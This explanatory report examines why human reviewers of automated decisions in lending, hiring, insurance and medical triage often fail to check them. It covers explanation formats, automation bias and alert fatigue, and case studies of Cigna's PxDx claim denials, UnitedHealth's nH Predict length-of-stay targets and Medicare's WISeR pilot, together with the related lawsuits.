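# Why human oversight interfaces for AI decisions about hiring, lending, insurance and medical triage often go unused

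## How people are meant to check AI decisions

Human oversight of AI decisions means enabling a person to monitor and judge an AI system's output and change it where it is wrong. Employers rely on it when software scores job applicants, banks when a model estimates whether a borrower will repay, insurers when a program proposes to refuse a claim, and hospitals when an algorithm ranks patients by urgency. The organisation usually gives a member of staff, the *reviewer*, an *oversight interface*, which is a screen that shows the AI's output, some of the reasons behind it and a way to change it. The reviewer may be a recruiter, a loan officer, an insurance doctor or a triage nurse. The AI's score, label or proposed decision is the *recommendation*, and a reviewer's decision that departs from it is an *override*.

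The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* uses "human oversight" to mean that at least one person actively monitors the system's operation, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. The paper calls human involvement "meaningful" only if it improves the decisions and is not a formality, and "effective" only if it has a tangible good result, such as preventing harm. A reviewer who approves every recommendation without reading it meets neither standard, even where the law requires a human check and the paperwork records one.

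### One loan application, start to finish

*A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) describes a loan applicant with a credit score of 580, an annual income of $28,000 and $10,000 of existing debt. In a typical system, these details and others, such as length of employment, go into a model that developers have fitted to the records of past borrowers. The model produces a single number, commonly an estimated probability of default, and the bank's software compares it with a cut-off. This applicant does not meet the cut-off, so the loan officer's screen shows "decline" next to the applicant's name.

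A loan officer can accept the AI's recommendation with a click, but checking it takes longer because the officer has to open the file, read the explanation and compare both with what they already know. Some of that knowledge will be *soft information*, meaning facts learned in conversation or from context that are not in the AI's data, such as an applicant's signed contract for a better-paid job starting next month. If the officer concludes that the recommendation is wrong, they override it, provided the bank allows this.

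Interfaces in use often show the recommendation separately from the evidence. *AI-Based Delirium Risk Prediction Compared With the Validated 4AT-Score Screening Tool* describes a hospital system whose ward overview shows a red icon for patients in the top 5% of predicted risk, a yellow one for roughly the next 10%, and an empty cell for everyone else. Clicking the cell opens a separate page with the patient's diagnoses, procedures, laboratory results and nursing assessments. To check whether the model has wrongly rated a patient as low-risk, a nurse must therefore click an empty cell.

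An interface can also warn people about problems with the AI itself. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hiring software that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor audio makes the transcript less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English. The hiring manager has a tool that monitors audio quality and transcription errors, because the reasons given for a score could look sensible even if they were based on words the applicant never said.

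### Kinds of explanation

An *explanation*, in this setting, is information about why the AI reached its recommendation in a particular case. A *feature attribution* lists which inputs pushed the score up or down, and by how much. For the applicant above, the list reads: credit score −0.35, income −0.25, existing debt −0.15, length of employment +0.10. These figures are SHAP values, the output of a widely used attribution method that borrows from game theory. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, give the rule that ties them together:

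model output = baseline + sum of the contributions of all the inputs

The four entries add up to −0.65, which puts this applicant's score 0.65 below the baseline. Here a minus sign counts against the applicant, but in the credit models that Geng and colleagues built, the output is the risk of default, so a minus sign counts in the applicant's favour. A loan officer who does not know which convention the bank uses may mistake factors that helped the applicant for ones that hurt. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of health staff's views, reports that decimals and negative values confused staff, who preferred whole-number percentages, simple bar charts and the patient's own results on the same screen.

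A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have produced a different result. Ideally, the change is as small as possible and every other input stays the same. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed the idea and illustrated it with a loan refusal, in which the applicant earned £30,000 and would have received the loan at £45,000. These explanations were meant for applicants, but they can also help a reviewer by showing which entry to check. For example, if the applicant's payslips show £46,000, the refusal resulted from a typing error.

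People can easily read too much into counterfactual explanations. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a 32-year-old with $4,000 in a current account whose bank advises them to reach $14,000. The applicant plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. That plan assumes that being two years older makes no difference, and that a balance above $14,000 works at least as well as exactly $14,000. For a complicated model, either assumption can be false, and the applicant can't tell from the explanation. Günther and colleagues want providers to state the limits alongside the advice. In their example based on German credit data, the advice to build up savings holds only if the applicant does not open a checking account.

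*Plain-language reasons* put the model's grounds into sentences. For the first applicant they might read: "The main reasons for declining are a low credit score and a low income; time in employment counted in the applicant's favour." Developers increasingly have a language model write such text from the feature attributions. Geng and colleagues found that three commercial models almost always kept the right top factors when the researchers supplied the ranking, but matched the credit model's real reasons poorly when they had to infer them. Even when the factors are supplied, the text can be wrong. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, gave a language model the four main drivers of a credit score, and in one audited case it reversed the direction of three of them. One case from a very small, dated model is weak evidence of how often current systems do this.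 Fluent text still needs checking, because a reviewer who saw only the sentences would have had no sign of the error.

### From an error to its correction

*Consultation* means opening the case information or the explanation and taking it into account before deciding. Opening a panel and closing it again does not count. Consultation is also only part of what has to happen before an AI error gets corrected. The reviewer must

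1. open the case,
2. understand the explanation,
3. recognise the error,
4. have the authority to change the result, and
5. change it.

Gaube and colleagues arrive at much the same sequence by asking what successful oversight requires. The relevant information has to be available, and the reviewer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. The reviewer must then have the permission, skill and willingness to act, and the action must be feasible within the time and cost the job allows.

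Because each step depends on the one before, the losses multiply. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 of them wrong. Reviewers open 40% of those 50 cases, which leaves 20. They recognise the error in half of the 20, and act on half of the errors they recognise:

50 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 5

Forty-five of the 50 errors go uncorrected, although a person had the chance to stop every one. The percentages are illustrative, and the calculation combines five steps into three rates (recognition includes understanding, and acting includes authority). Even with the five steps counted separately and an 80% success rate at each, reviewers would correct only about 16 of the 50 errors.

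The share of faulty cases that reviewers open limits how many errors they can correct. If they open 40% of those cases, they can correct at most 20 errors, even with perfect explanations and unlimited authority. If they opened every case and the other rates stayed the same, they would correct 12 or 13. The 40% refers to faulty cases, not all cases, so reviewers who open few files but choose the suspicious ones can do better than you would expect from their overall opening rate.

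In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people with expertise in psychology or computer science to oversee an AI that had graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to review 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds each. They often tried to recheck every test and found this ineffective and frustrating.

The later steps can fail even when the reviewer has read everything. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) cites a growing number of studies in which end users such as doctors and teachers could not act on the explanations they received. Reviewers can also have formal authority that is hard to use in practice. The EDPS describes Polish employment advisers who were allowed to override a system that sorted job seekers into categories of support. The advisers had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers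 discouraged or forbade overrides.

### Over-trust, distrust and fatigue

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It does the most damage at the recognition step, when a reviewer has opened the case and has evidence of an error on the screen but discounts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes between overlooking a problem that the system failed to flag and acting on wrong advice, and notes that the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. They had the images in front of them, so a failure to open the case cannot explain the drop. In the arithmetic above, if automation bias cut recognition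 from a half to a fifth, the number of corrected errors would drop from five to two.

*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when following it would give better results. The term comes from 2015 work by Dietvorst and colleagues. According to *Human aversion?* (2025), they found that people penalise an algorithm for errors they would forgive in a human. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) adds that the aversion is often stronger among experts in the field. This is a problem because experts are usually chosen as reviewers. Aversion affects the last step, when the reviewer acts, by leading them to override correct recommendations. The earlier example contains 950 correct decisions, and if reviewers wrongly overrode 1% of them, they would create nine or ten new errors while correcting five old ones.

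*Alert fatigue* is the decline in attention to warnings when many of them turn out to be false or unhelpful. It mostly affects the first step, before anyone has opened anything. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. Some said they no longer noticed certain alerts. Others recognised an alert by its title or colour and dismissed it without reading further; one compared the work to "whack-a-mole". A few described a different kind of fatigue, from alerts that took too much effort to interpret. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%, but an override may be a response to a duplicate message or a known exception, or a sound clinical decision (*Hospital Digital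 Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*).

### Ignoring the explanation and ignoring the AI

Ignoring an AI's explanation is a different failure from ignoring the AI itself. A loan officer who accepts the AI's "decline" without opening the reasons has ignored the explanation but followed the AI, so its errors reach applicants. A doctor who never looks at a risk score and treats patients as before has ignored the AI, so patients avoid its errors but don't benefit from its good predictions.

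Something close to the doctor's case happened in a trial of an AI risk score for kidney transplant patients. According to *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*, the model predicted well which of the 76 patients would lose their transplant, but the trial found no benefit from showing physicians the score. In a survey afterwards, one physician reported using it 100% of the time, and all the others reported between 0 and 30%. These self-reports are rough, but they make non-use a plausible reason for the lack of benefit. Better explanations of the score would have done little for physicians who weren't looking at it. A count of unopened explanations would include both the loan officer and the doctor, so telling the two failures apart also requires a record of whether the final decisions followed the AI.

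Published usage logs from deployed systems are scarce, so it is unclear how often reviewers open the information they are given. Research does not fill this gap. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, describe the field as largely conceptual or confined to controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. In the experiments that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviewed, most participants were novices, and about a third of the studies simulated the AI. Researchers rarely test explanations with people, as *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found. Of the 20 medical imaging studies in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, two showed explanations to clinical staff, and none checked whether the staff understood them or decided differently because of them.

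Published figures tend to measure how often reviewers agree with the system. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. That rate doesn't show whether the officers studied the files before agreeing. Checking that requires a record of what they opened, or *seeded cases*, which are cases with a known error placed among the real ones to test whether reviewers notice.

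## Cigna: batch sign-off of insurance claim denials

Cigna, a US insurer, covers or administers health plans for 18 million people. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation with The Capitol Forum that drew on internal documents and interviews with former staff. It described a system called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") that let company doctors deny claims without opening the patient's file.

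PxDx checks claims against a list. Many people would not call it AI because it makes no statistical prediction, unlike nH Predict, a tool that other insurers have used to estimate how long patients need care. But the human role is the same, because software proposed a denial and a doctor had to approve it.

### From claim to denial letter

As ProPublica describes it, a claim went through these steps:

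1. The patient had a test or treatment, and the provider sent Cigna a claim with a code for the procedure and a code for the diagnosis.
2. Software compared the two codes with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepted that procedure.
3. If the codes matched, Cigna could pay automatically.
4. If they did not match, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims.
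5. The medical director signed the denials in batches, and the patient received a letter saying that the service was not "medically necessary".

"We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 claims took about ten seconds.

Under the older, slower procedure, a nurse screened each claim and a medical director reviewed it. Former executives said that a denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. It was cheaper to pay small claims than to deny them. Alan Muney, Cigna's former chief medical officer, helped develop PxDx to solve this problem, and said his team had built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare.

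Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with persistent bone pain, received one of the denial letters. His doctor had suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay for the test. The medical director who signed the letter denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month of 2022.

### What 1.2 seconds per claim amounts to

Over two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to the documents that ProPublica saw. That comes to about 100 hours of work:

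300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

The doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Over two months, one colleague denied more than 80,000 and another more than 63,000. If all these figures cover the same period, those three people issued most of the total denials. At 1.2 seconds each, the first doctor's roughly 60,000 denials a month would take 20 hours, or about an hour per working day.

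Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure, but at 60,000 claims a month, or about 3,000 per working day, a doctor who did nothing else for eight hours would have less than ten seconds to read each one. The counts come from an internal spreadsheet with a column headed "PxDx". Former Cigna doctors said the numbers were denials, and Cigna did not answer detailed questions about them.

An average over batches can't show how long a doctor spent on any one claim. A batch of 50 at the average pace takes a minute, and the doctor might have glanced at every line or spent the whole minute on one claim and ignored the other 49. The average does limit how common longer reviews could have been:

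largest possible share of claims reviewed for at least *t* seconds = 1.2 ÷ *t*

At most 6,000 of the 300,000 claims (2%) can have had a full minute of review, and at most 1,200 (0.4%) can have had five minutes. Each maximum assumes that the doctors spent no time on the remaining claims. Van Terheyden's claim could have been one of the few that got this much time, but that is very unlikely.

ProPublica did not report how Cigna measured the time. If Cigna counted only the time the batch was on the screen, it would have missed anything a doctor read elsewhere.

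### Cigna's reply

Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it was "incorrect" to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them, but declined to give details. Its lawyers later called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides of a lawsuit over PxDx summarised their positions. Cigna's lawyers wrote that its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information" submitted with the claim. They said the review could be efficient because Cigna had already based its coverage policies on the medical literature.

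Medical records are not on that list, so Cigna and its critics seem to agree that a doctor could approve a denial without them. They disagree about whether the doctor studied the items that are on it. A doctor who knows a policy by heart can check two codes in a few seconds, though not at the former doctor's pace of a fifth of a second per claim. But checking the codes against the policy mostly repeats what the software has just done. It could catch a mistake in the software's list, but not a wrong code from the provider or a good reason for the test found only in the patient's notes.

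Cigna also says PxDx is meant to speed up payment. This is plausible for claims that match, since nobody has to review them. ProPublica could not determine how many claims PxDx approved, so outsiders can't weigh the faster payments against the denials.

An internal presentation from 2014 shows that Cigna also used the list to deny claims of a kind it had been paying. At the time, Cigna paid every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system, which can reveal nerve damage from diabetes, without review, so PxDx had no review to speed up. Officials estimated that adding the test to the list would let Cigna turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. They noted that this would "create a negative customer experience", but Cigna added the test.

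*Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* (Hilton, 2024) also quotes a company statement that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm", that it does not deny anyone care because the review happens after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra when Cigna denies a claim. The last point has some support, since Cigna's lawyers say most of its contracts protect patients from being billed for the balance by in-network providers. That would reduce the harm to patients, but it has no bearing on whether a doctor looked at the claim.

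The same statement compares PxDx to processes at the federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid. According to ProPublica, the Medicare and Medicaid system blocks wrongly coded claims but does not reject claims on medical grounds, whereas PxDx does. Cigna (2025) admitted in its formal answer to the lawsuit that it used PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

### Why the file stayed closed

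ProPublica reports that Cigna's doctors never had to open a file to deny a claim, but it does not report that Cigna forbade them to open one. The workflow discouraged reading because signing was much faster. One signature could deny 50 claims, and at the reported average, a doctor who spent two minutes reading one file could have signed 100 denials in that time. Cigna also sent each medical director a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. A doctor who stopped to read files would have looked slow on it, even if the reading had prevented a wrongful denial.

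Cigna may not have had the medical records for some claims. In its motion to dismiss the lawsuit, Cigna (2024) describes a claim that it handled outside PxDx. It told the patient it needed more information, and two months later it closed the claim because the medical records it had requested had not arrived. A reviewer who wants to consult a file may therefore have to request it and wait, which is hard to do while signing 3,000 denials a day.

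The savings also depended on skipping this work. Cigna's estimate for the nerve test works out to about $135 saved per denied claim, while an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Reviewing each of these claims in the ordinary way would probably have cost Cigna more than it saved by denying them. Muney told ProPublica that manual review would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more medical directors. At five minutes per claim, reviewing the 300,000 claims would have taken 25,000 hours, or nearly 80 doctors working full-time for the two months.

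Denying claims in batches can be reasonable, but only when the codes contain everything that matters. If a procedure is never justified for a given diagnosis, a doctor can make one decision for 50 claims with that pair of codes. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the system was unfair to patients, and that the claims queued for denial lacked basic information such as race and gender.

A former Cigna official who helped conceive the programme said that colleagues thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", but that the legal department approved it. The Maryland Insurance Administration told ProPublica that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would struggle to comply with state law.

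### The California lawsuit

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* is a proposed class action, meaning the patients want to represent everyone in the same position. They are suing under ERISA, the federal law governing employers' benefit plans, and California's unfair competition law.

The latest substantive ruling is the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It decided which claims could proceed but did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had behaved as the patients allege. When a court decides whether a complaint states a valid claim, it assumes the factual allegations are true. The patients took the figures of 300,000 denials and 1.2 seconds from ProPublica, and the order repeats them without confirming them.

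The court made one finding from evidence, in Cigna's favour. A Cigna medical officer declared that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that the company had no such letters for three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named. The plaintiffs offered no contrary evidence, and the court found no genuine dispute that PxDx had not reviewed those three people's claims. The court also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits, because none had identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.

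The surviving claims concern the doctor's role. The patients say their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna replied that its doctors were the ones using PxDx. The court rejected this reading of the plans, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The court was interpreting what the plans require, and the plaintiffs still have to prove that Cigna's doctors did no more than push the button.

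The court reached a similar view on a California rule that only a licensed physician or other competent health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. The rule predates SB 1120, the state's 2024 law on AI in such decisions. The court reasoned that, on the facts alleged, doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

The plaintiffs chose not to amend their complaint. In its answer, Cigna denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted that it had used PxDx on claims from two of the three remaining plaintiffs, Randall Rentsch and Abdulhussein Abbas, and had denied some of the services. Abbas left the case by agreement in August 2026 (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026), leaving Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh as the only plaintiffs.

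Later that month, both sides asked for more time in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). They proposed that the plaintiffs apply for class status by 29 October 2026. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. By then, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. If these include records of how long doctors spent on each batch, they could settle the dispute over the 1.2-second figure.

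### Why few patients appeal

Patients can appeal PxDx denials, and Cigna's lawyers say that its doctors would reverse a denial if they received evidence that the service was necessary. In one internal document, Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal. In a passage of their complaint quoted by Hilton, the plaintiffs say that roughly 0.2% of policyholders appeal denied claims. For 300,000 denials, these rates would mean 15,000 and 600 appeals, respectively. Neither figure is a count of actual PxDx appeals, and no success rate has been reported. Even at a 5% appeal rate, no Cigna doctor would have considered the great majority of the claims again after the batch signature.

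PxDx covers mainly tests and treatments that cost a few hundred dollars, and appealing a denial is a nuisance. Former employees said Cigna knew that many patients would rather pay than appeal. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who was not involved in developing PxDx, explained the economics to ProPublica by asking, "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?"

There are also more innocent reasons for a low appeal rate. Patients who owe nothing have little reason to appeal, and The Cigna Group says on its public fact page about PxDx that a denied claim can simply be resubmitted with an updated diagnosis code. A low appeal rate is therefore poor evidence of whether the denials were right.

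Van Terheyden, who was a physician himself and found the letter's vague wording suspicious, did appeal. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although documenting a deficiency requires a test. He then went to an independent reviewer, who read his medical record and decided, seven months after the test, that it had been necessary. Cigna eventually paid the $350. The first Cigna doctor might have denied the claim even after opening the file, since the second cited the records and still refused it.

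## nH Predict and Medicare's WISeR pilot: targets and pay in insurance review

Cigna's doctors could deny a claim without learning anything about the patient, but case managers at naviHealth, which manages care after hospital stays for several US insurers, visited or phoned their patients. They often thought patients needed more care than the software predicted. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents and interviewed former staff, who said that acting on this view put their jobs at risk. In WISeR, a government pilot that began in January 2026, the pressure comes from pay, because the companies that screen requests for treatment can earn money by refusing a request but not by approving it.

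### What nH Predict forecasts

Medicare is the US federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some people with disabilities. Private insurers run a publicly funded alternative, Medicare Advantage. After a hospital stay, many patients need weeks of nursing and therapy in a nursing home. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days of this care. A Medicare Advantage insurer reviews the patient's progress and stops paying when it decides they no longer qualify.

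naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, forecasts how long the stay will last. It compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with the records of 6 million earlier patients. The result is a six-page report with an estimated length of stay, a target discharge date and the help the patient is likely to need. UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, began using naviHealth's services in 2019 and bought the company in 2020. It renamed the unit Home & Community Care in 2024, as Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

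Ross and Herman describe a case manager working on the file of a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes. The case manager entered the man's diagnoses and answered questions from drop-down menus, such as how much trouble he had eating with a spoon. Within minutes, the software gave an estimate of 17 days. The case manager doubted it, but could not tell who the earlier patients behind the estimate were or whether they had received enough care. The man was one of 27 patients on the case manager's list, which had recently grown to 40 in one week.

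The length of similar patients' stays also doesn't measure how long this patient needs to stay. Some people leave a nursing home because they run out of money, the physician and researcher Ziad Obermeyer told STAT. Several former employees still found the tool helpful for understanding patients' needs, but they objected to how managers applied it.

### Who can approve and who can deny

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of the process. Case managers, officially called "care coordinators", are usually nurses or therapists. They may approve more care but may not deny it. If a case manager can't tell whether a patient still qualifies, they refer the case to a medical director, who is a doctor. Only medical directors can issue denials. naviHealth employs about 2,000 case managers and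 122 medical directors.

UnitedHealth says the medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict, but that case managers use the tool to help decide when to check whether a patient still qualifies for coverage. Ross and Herman report that naviHealth told case managers to time these reviews so that patients could leave on the exact day the tool predicted.

### The 1% target

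According to the internal documents, naviHealth told case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the forecast in 2022, and cut the margin to less than 1% for 2023. The company added up the days for all of a case manager's patients, so if the software forecast 100 days in total for ten patients, the 2023 target allowed them no more than 101.

That leaves very little room. For 27 patients with a forecast of 17 days each, the allowance is

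27 × 17 × 0.01 = 4.6 days

LeadingAge, which represents nursing homes, told a Senate investigation about a patient who needed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond the 13.2-day stay that nH Predict forecast. Those 16 days would be more than three times the allowance for all 27 patients, so the case manager could then meet the target only if other patients left earlier than forecast.

Case managers would also miss the target by chance. Suppose the forecasts are right on average, but individual patients' needs vary around them with a standard deviation of eight days. The total for 27 patients would have a standard deviation of about 42 days (8 × √27), and the allowance is only 4.6 days. A case manager who gave every patient exactly the right amount of care would exceed the target nearly half the time with 27 patients, and more than a third of the time with 270. The eight days are an assumption,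 but with five, the chance of exceeding the target with 27 patients would still be above 40%.

Former staff said that missing the target could get them disciplined or fired, whether or not Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, was fired in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the one for length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so her case doesn't clearly show that missing the length-of-stay target alone could get someone fired. Other staff said that when they repeatedly tried to extend care past the forecast date, managers asked whether they needed retraining.

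One training document told case managers that if a nursing home called a discharge unsafe, they should explain that the forecast came from a comparison with similar patients around the country and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" A naviHealth spokesperson said the aim was to draw out evidence for a longer stay. The question invites soft information, but a case manager who acted on a good answer would move further from the target.

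Case managers also could not count on a doctor to read their objections. Lynch and others said naviHealth turned down most of their requests for extensions. In 2021, staff complained that one doctor kept overturning their recommendations for continued care. A supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". naviHealth told STAT that it was not aware of these complaints and that it trains its doctors to read every document in a case.

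### UnitedHealth's denial

UnitedHealth says naviHealth neither uses the tool to deny care nor gives staff incentives to deny it. The company says the 1% target is based on company-wide data, is one of several performance measures and does not apply to any individual patient's care. In court, it has agreed to produce documents showing that medical directors' pay does not depend on how many requests they approve or deny.

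If so, the doctors who issue denials have no direct financial reason to follow the forecast. But the targets STAT found were for case managers. UnitedHealth argues that those targets are irrelevant to the lawsuit against it because case managers can't deny care. They can approve it, though, which keeps the patient covered without involving a doctor. Every extra day they approve counts towards their total, so the target penalises them for using this authority.

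One older case also fits poorly with the claim that doctors do not rely on the tool. In 2019, nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of care. Two days before she received a denial, a naviHealth medical director cited that number when asserting that she no longer qualified. Her medical notes showed that she could not dress or go to the bathroom alone, and a federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". However, Walter's insurer was not UnitedHealth, and a doctor can cite a forecast without basing the decision on it.

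### The Lokken lawsuit

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs pursue their claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the plaintiffs say the company used AI instead. The court has not yet decided whether it did.

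UnitedHealth asked to split evidence gathering into two stages, starting with whether nH Predict had replaced doctors, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused. Its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required the company to hand over documents on how the tool works, the savings it expected on post-hospital care, and whether it designed the tool to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also produce records of performance reviews, pay and discipline for care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. These records could show what happened to staff who departed from the tool's forecast. The plaintiffs will not get the source code, or the data and medical guidelines behind the tool.

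According to a 2024 Senate report that the order also cites, UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of having a new company run the reviews.

By August 2026, the two sides were arguing about money. The plaintiffs say in the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that customers overpaid for plans that lacked the promised human review. UnitedHealth wanted to add a defence that limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator, and it filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) on 4 September. The court has yet to rule on whether the case can proceed as a class action. Humana, another insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit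 that also alleges a 1% target, as Becker's reported in *Humana used AI tool from UnitedHealth to deny Medicare Advantage claims*.

### Why the "90% error rate" is not an error rate

The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Class Action Complaint* (2023) says that UnitedHealth knew its model had a "90% error rate". As Healthcare Dive explains, the plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. The complaint also gives the same 0.2% appeal rate as the Cigna lawsuit. Healthcare Dive takes this figure from an analysis of 2021 denials by KFF, a health research organisation, so it is not a count of nH Predict appeals.

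Suppose both figures are right and an insurer issues 100,000 denials. Patients appeal 200 of them and win 180. Those 180 reversals are 90% of the appeals but only 0.18% of the denials, and nobody has rechecked the other 99,800. If *u* is the share of unappealed denials that were wrong, then

error rate among denials = (0.002 × 0.90) + (0.998 × *u*)

The error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if every unappealed denial was right, to 99.98%, if every one was wrong, so the appeals barely narrow the range. The calculation also leaves out approvals. If the insurer approved another 400,000 requests, the 180 reversals would amount to 0.036% of its 500,000 decisions.

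Appealed denials are not a random sample of all denials. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would push the reversal rate above the true error rate. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal or die before their appeal ends, which lowers the reversal rate.

Appeals can also be decided wrongly. Dolores Millam, who had a broken leg and could not put weight on it, lost two appeals before a judge ruled that UnitedHealth should pay for her stay in full. nH Predict forecasts a number of days rather than issuing a denial, so its error is the difference between that number and the days the patient needs. The reversal of a denial does not measure that difference.

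Independent doctors could produce a better estimate of the error rate by re-examining a random sample of denials. With 400 cases, the margin of error would be at most about five percentage points. UnitedHealth says that it offered the plaintiffs records for a random sample of the proposed class, to help identify more of the staff involved, and that the plaintiffs never responded. Those records could also help measure the error rate.

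### How WISeR screens requests

Traditional Medicare has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. Under WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington need advance approval for 13 services, such as steroid injections into the spine and electrical nerve stimulators. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, chose six technology companies that had managed such approvals for other health plans.

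Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which can encourage them to order too many. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, acknowledges this argument for the pilot but concludes that WISeR delays critical care.

A doctor sends a request to the company responsible for the state, and the company uses AI to help check it against Medicare's coverage rules. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the company can refuse a request only after a licensed clinician reviews it and confirms that it does not meet the rules. The doctor may resubmit a refused request any number of times and may ask to discuss it with a clinician. If the doctor treats the patient without sending a request first, a clinician reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

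For advance requests, the rule requires a human to check refusals but not approvals. This protects patients from wrongful refusals by the software. It also means the company loses a possible fee when a clinician disagrees with a proposed refusal.

### What a refusal earns

CMS pays the companies a share of the savings from requests they refuse. HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff, reports that the American Hospital Association puts the share at 10–20% and calls it a "perverse incentive". To calculate the payment, CMS starts from Medicare's average spending on the service in the region, then applies a discount, the company's percentage and an adjustment for quality. Before the discount and the quality adjustment, a company with a 15% share would earn $150 for refusing a $1,000 procedure. If it approved the procedure, it would earn nothing and still have to pay for the review.

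CMS says several safeguards discourage wrongful refusals. It audits decisions, cuts payments to companies that are inaccurate or slow, and can remove them from the pilot. It pays only once per patient for a given service, and the company bears the cost of handling every resubmission. If a resubmission or appeal succeeds, the company does not keep the fee.

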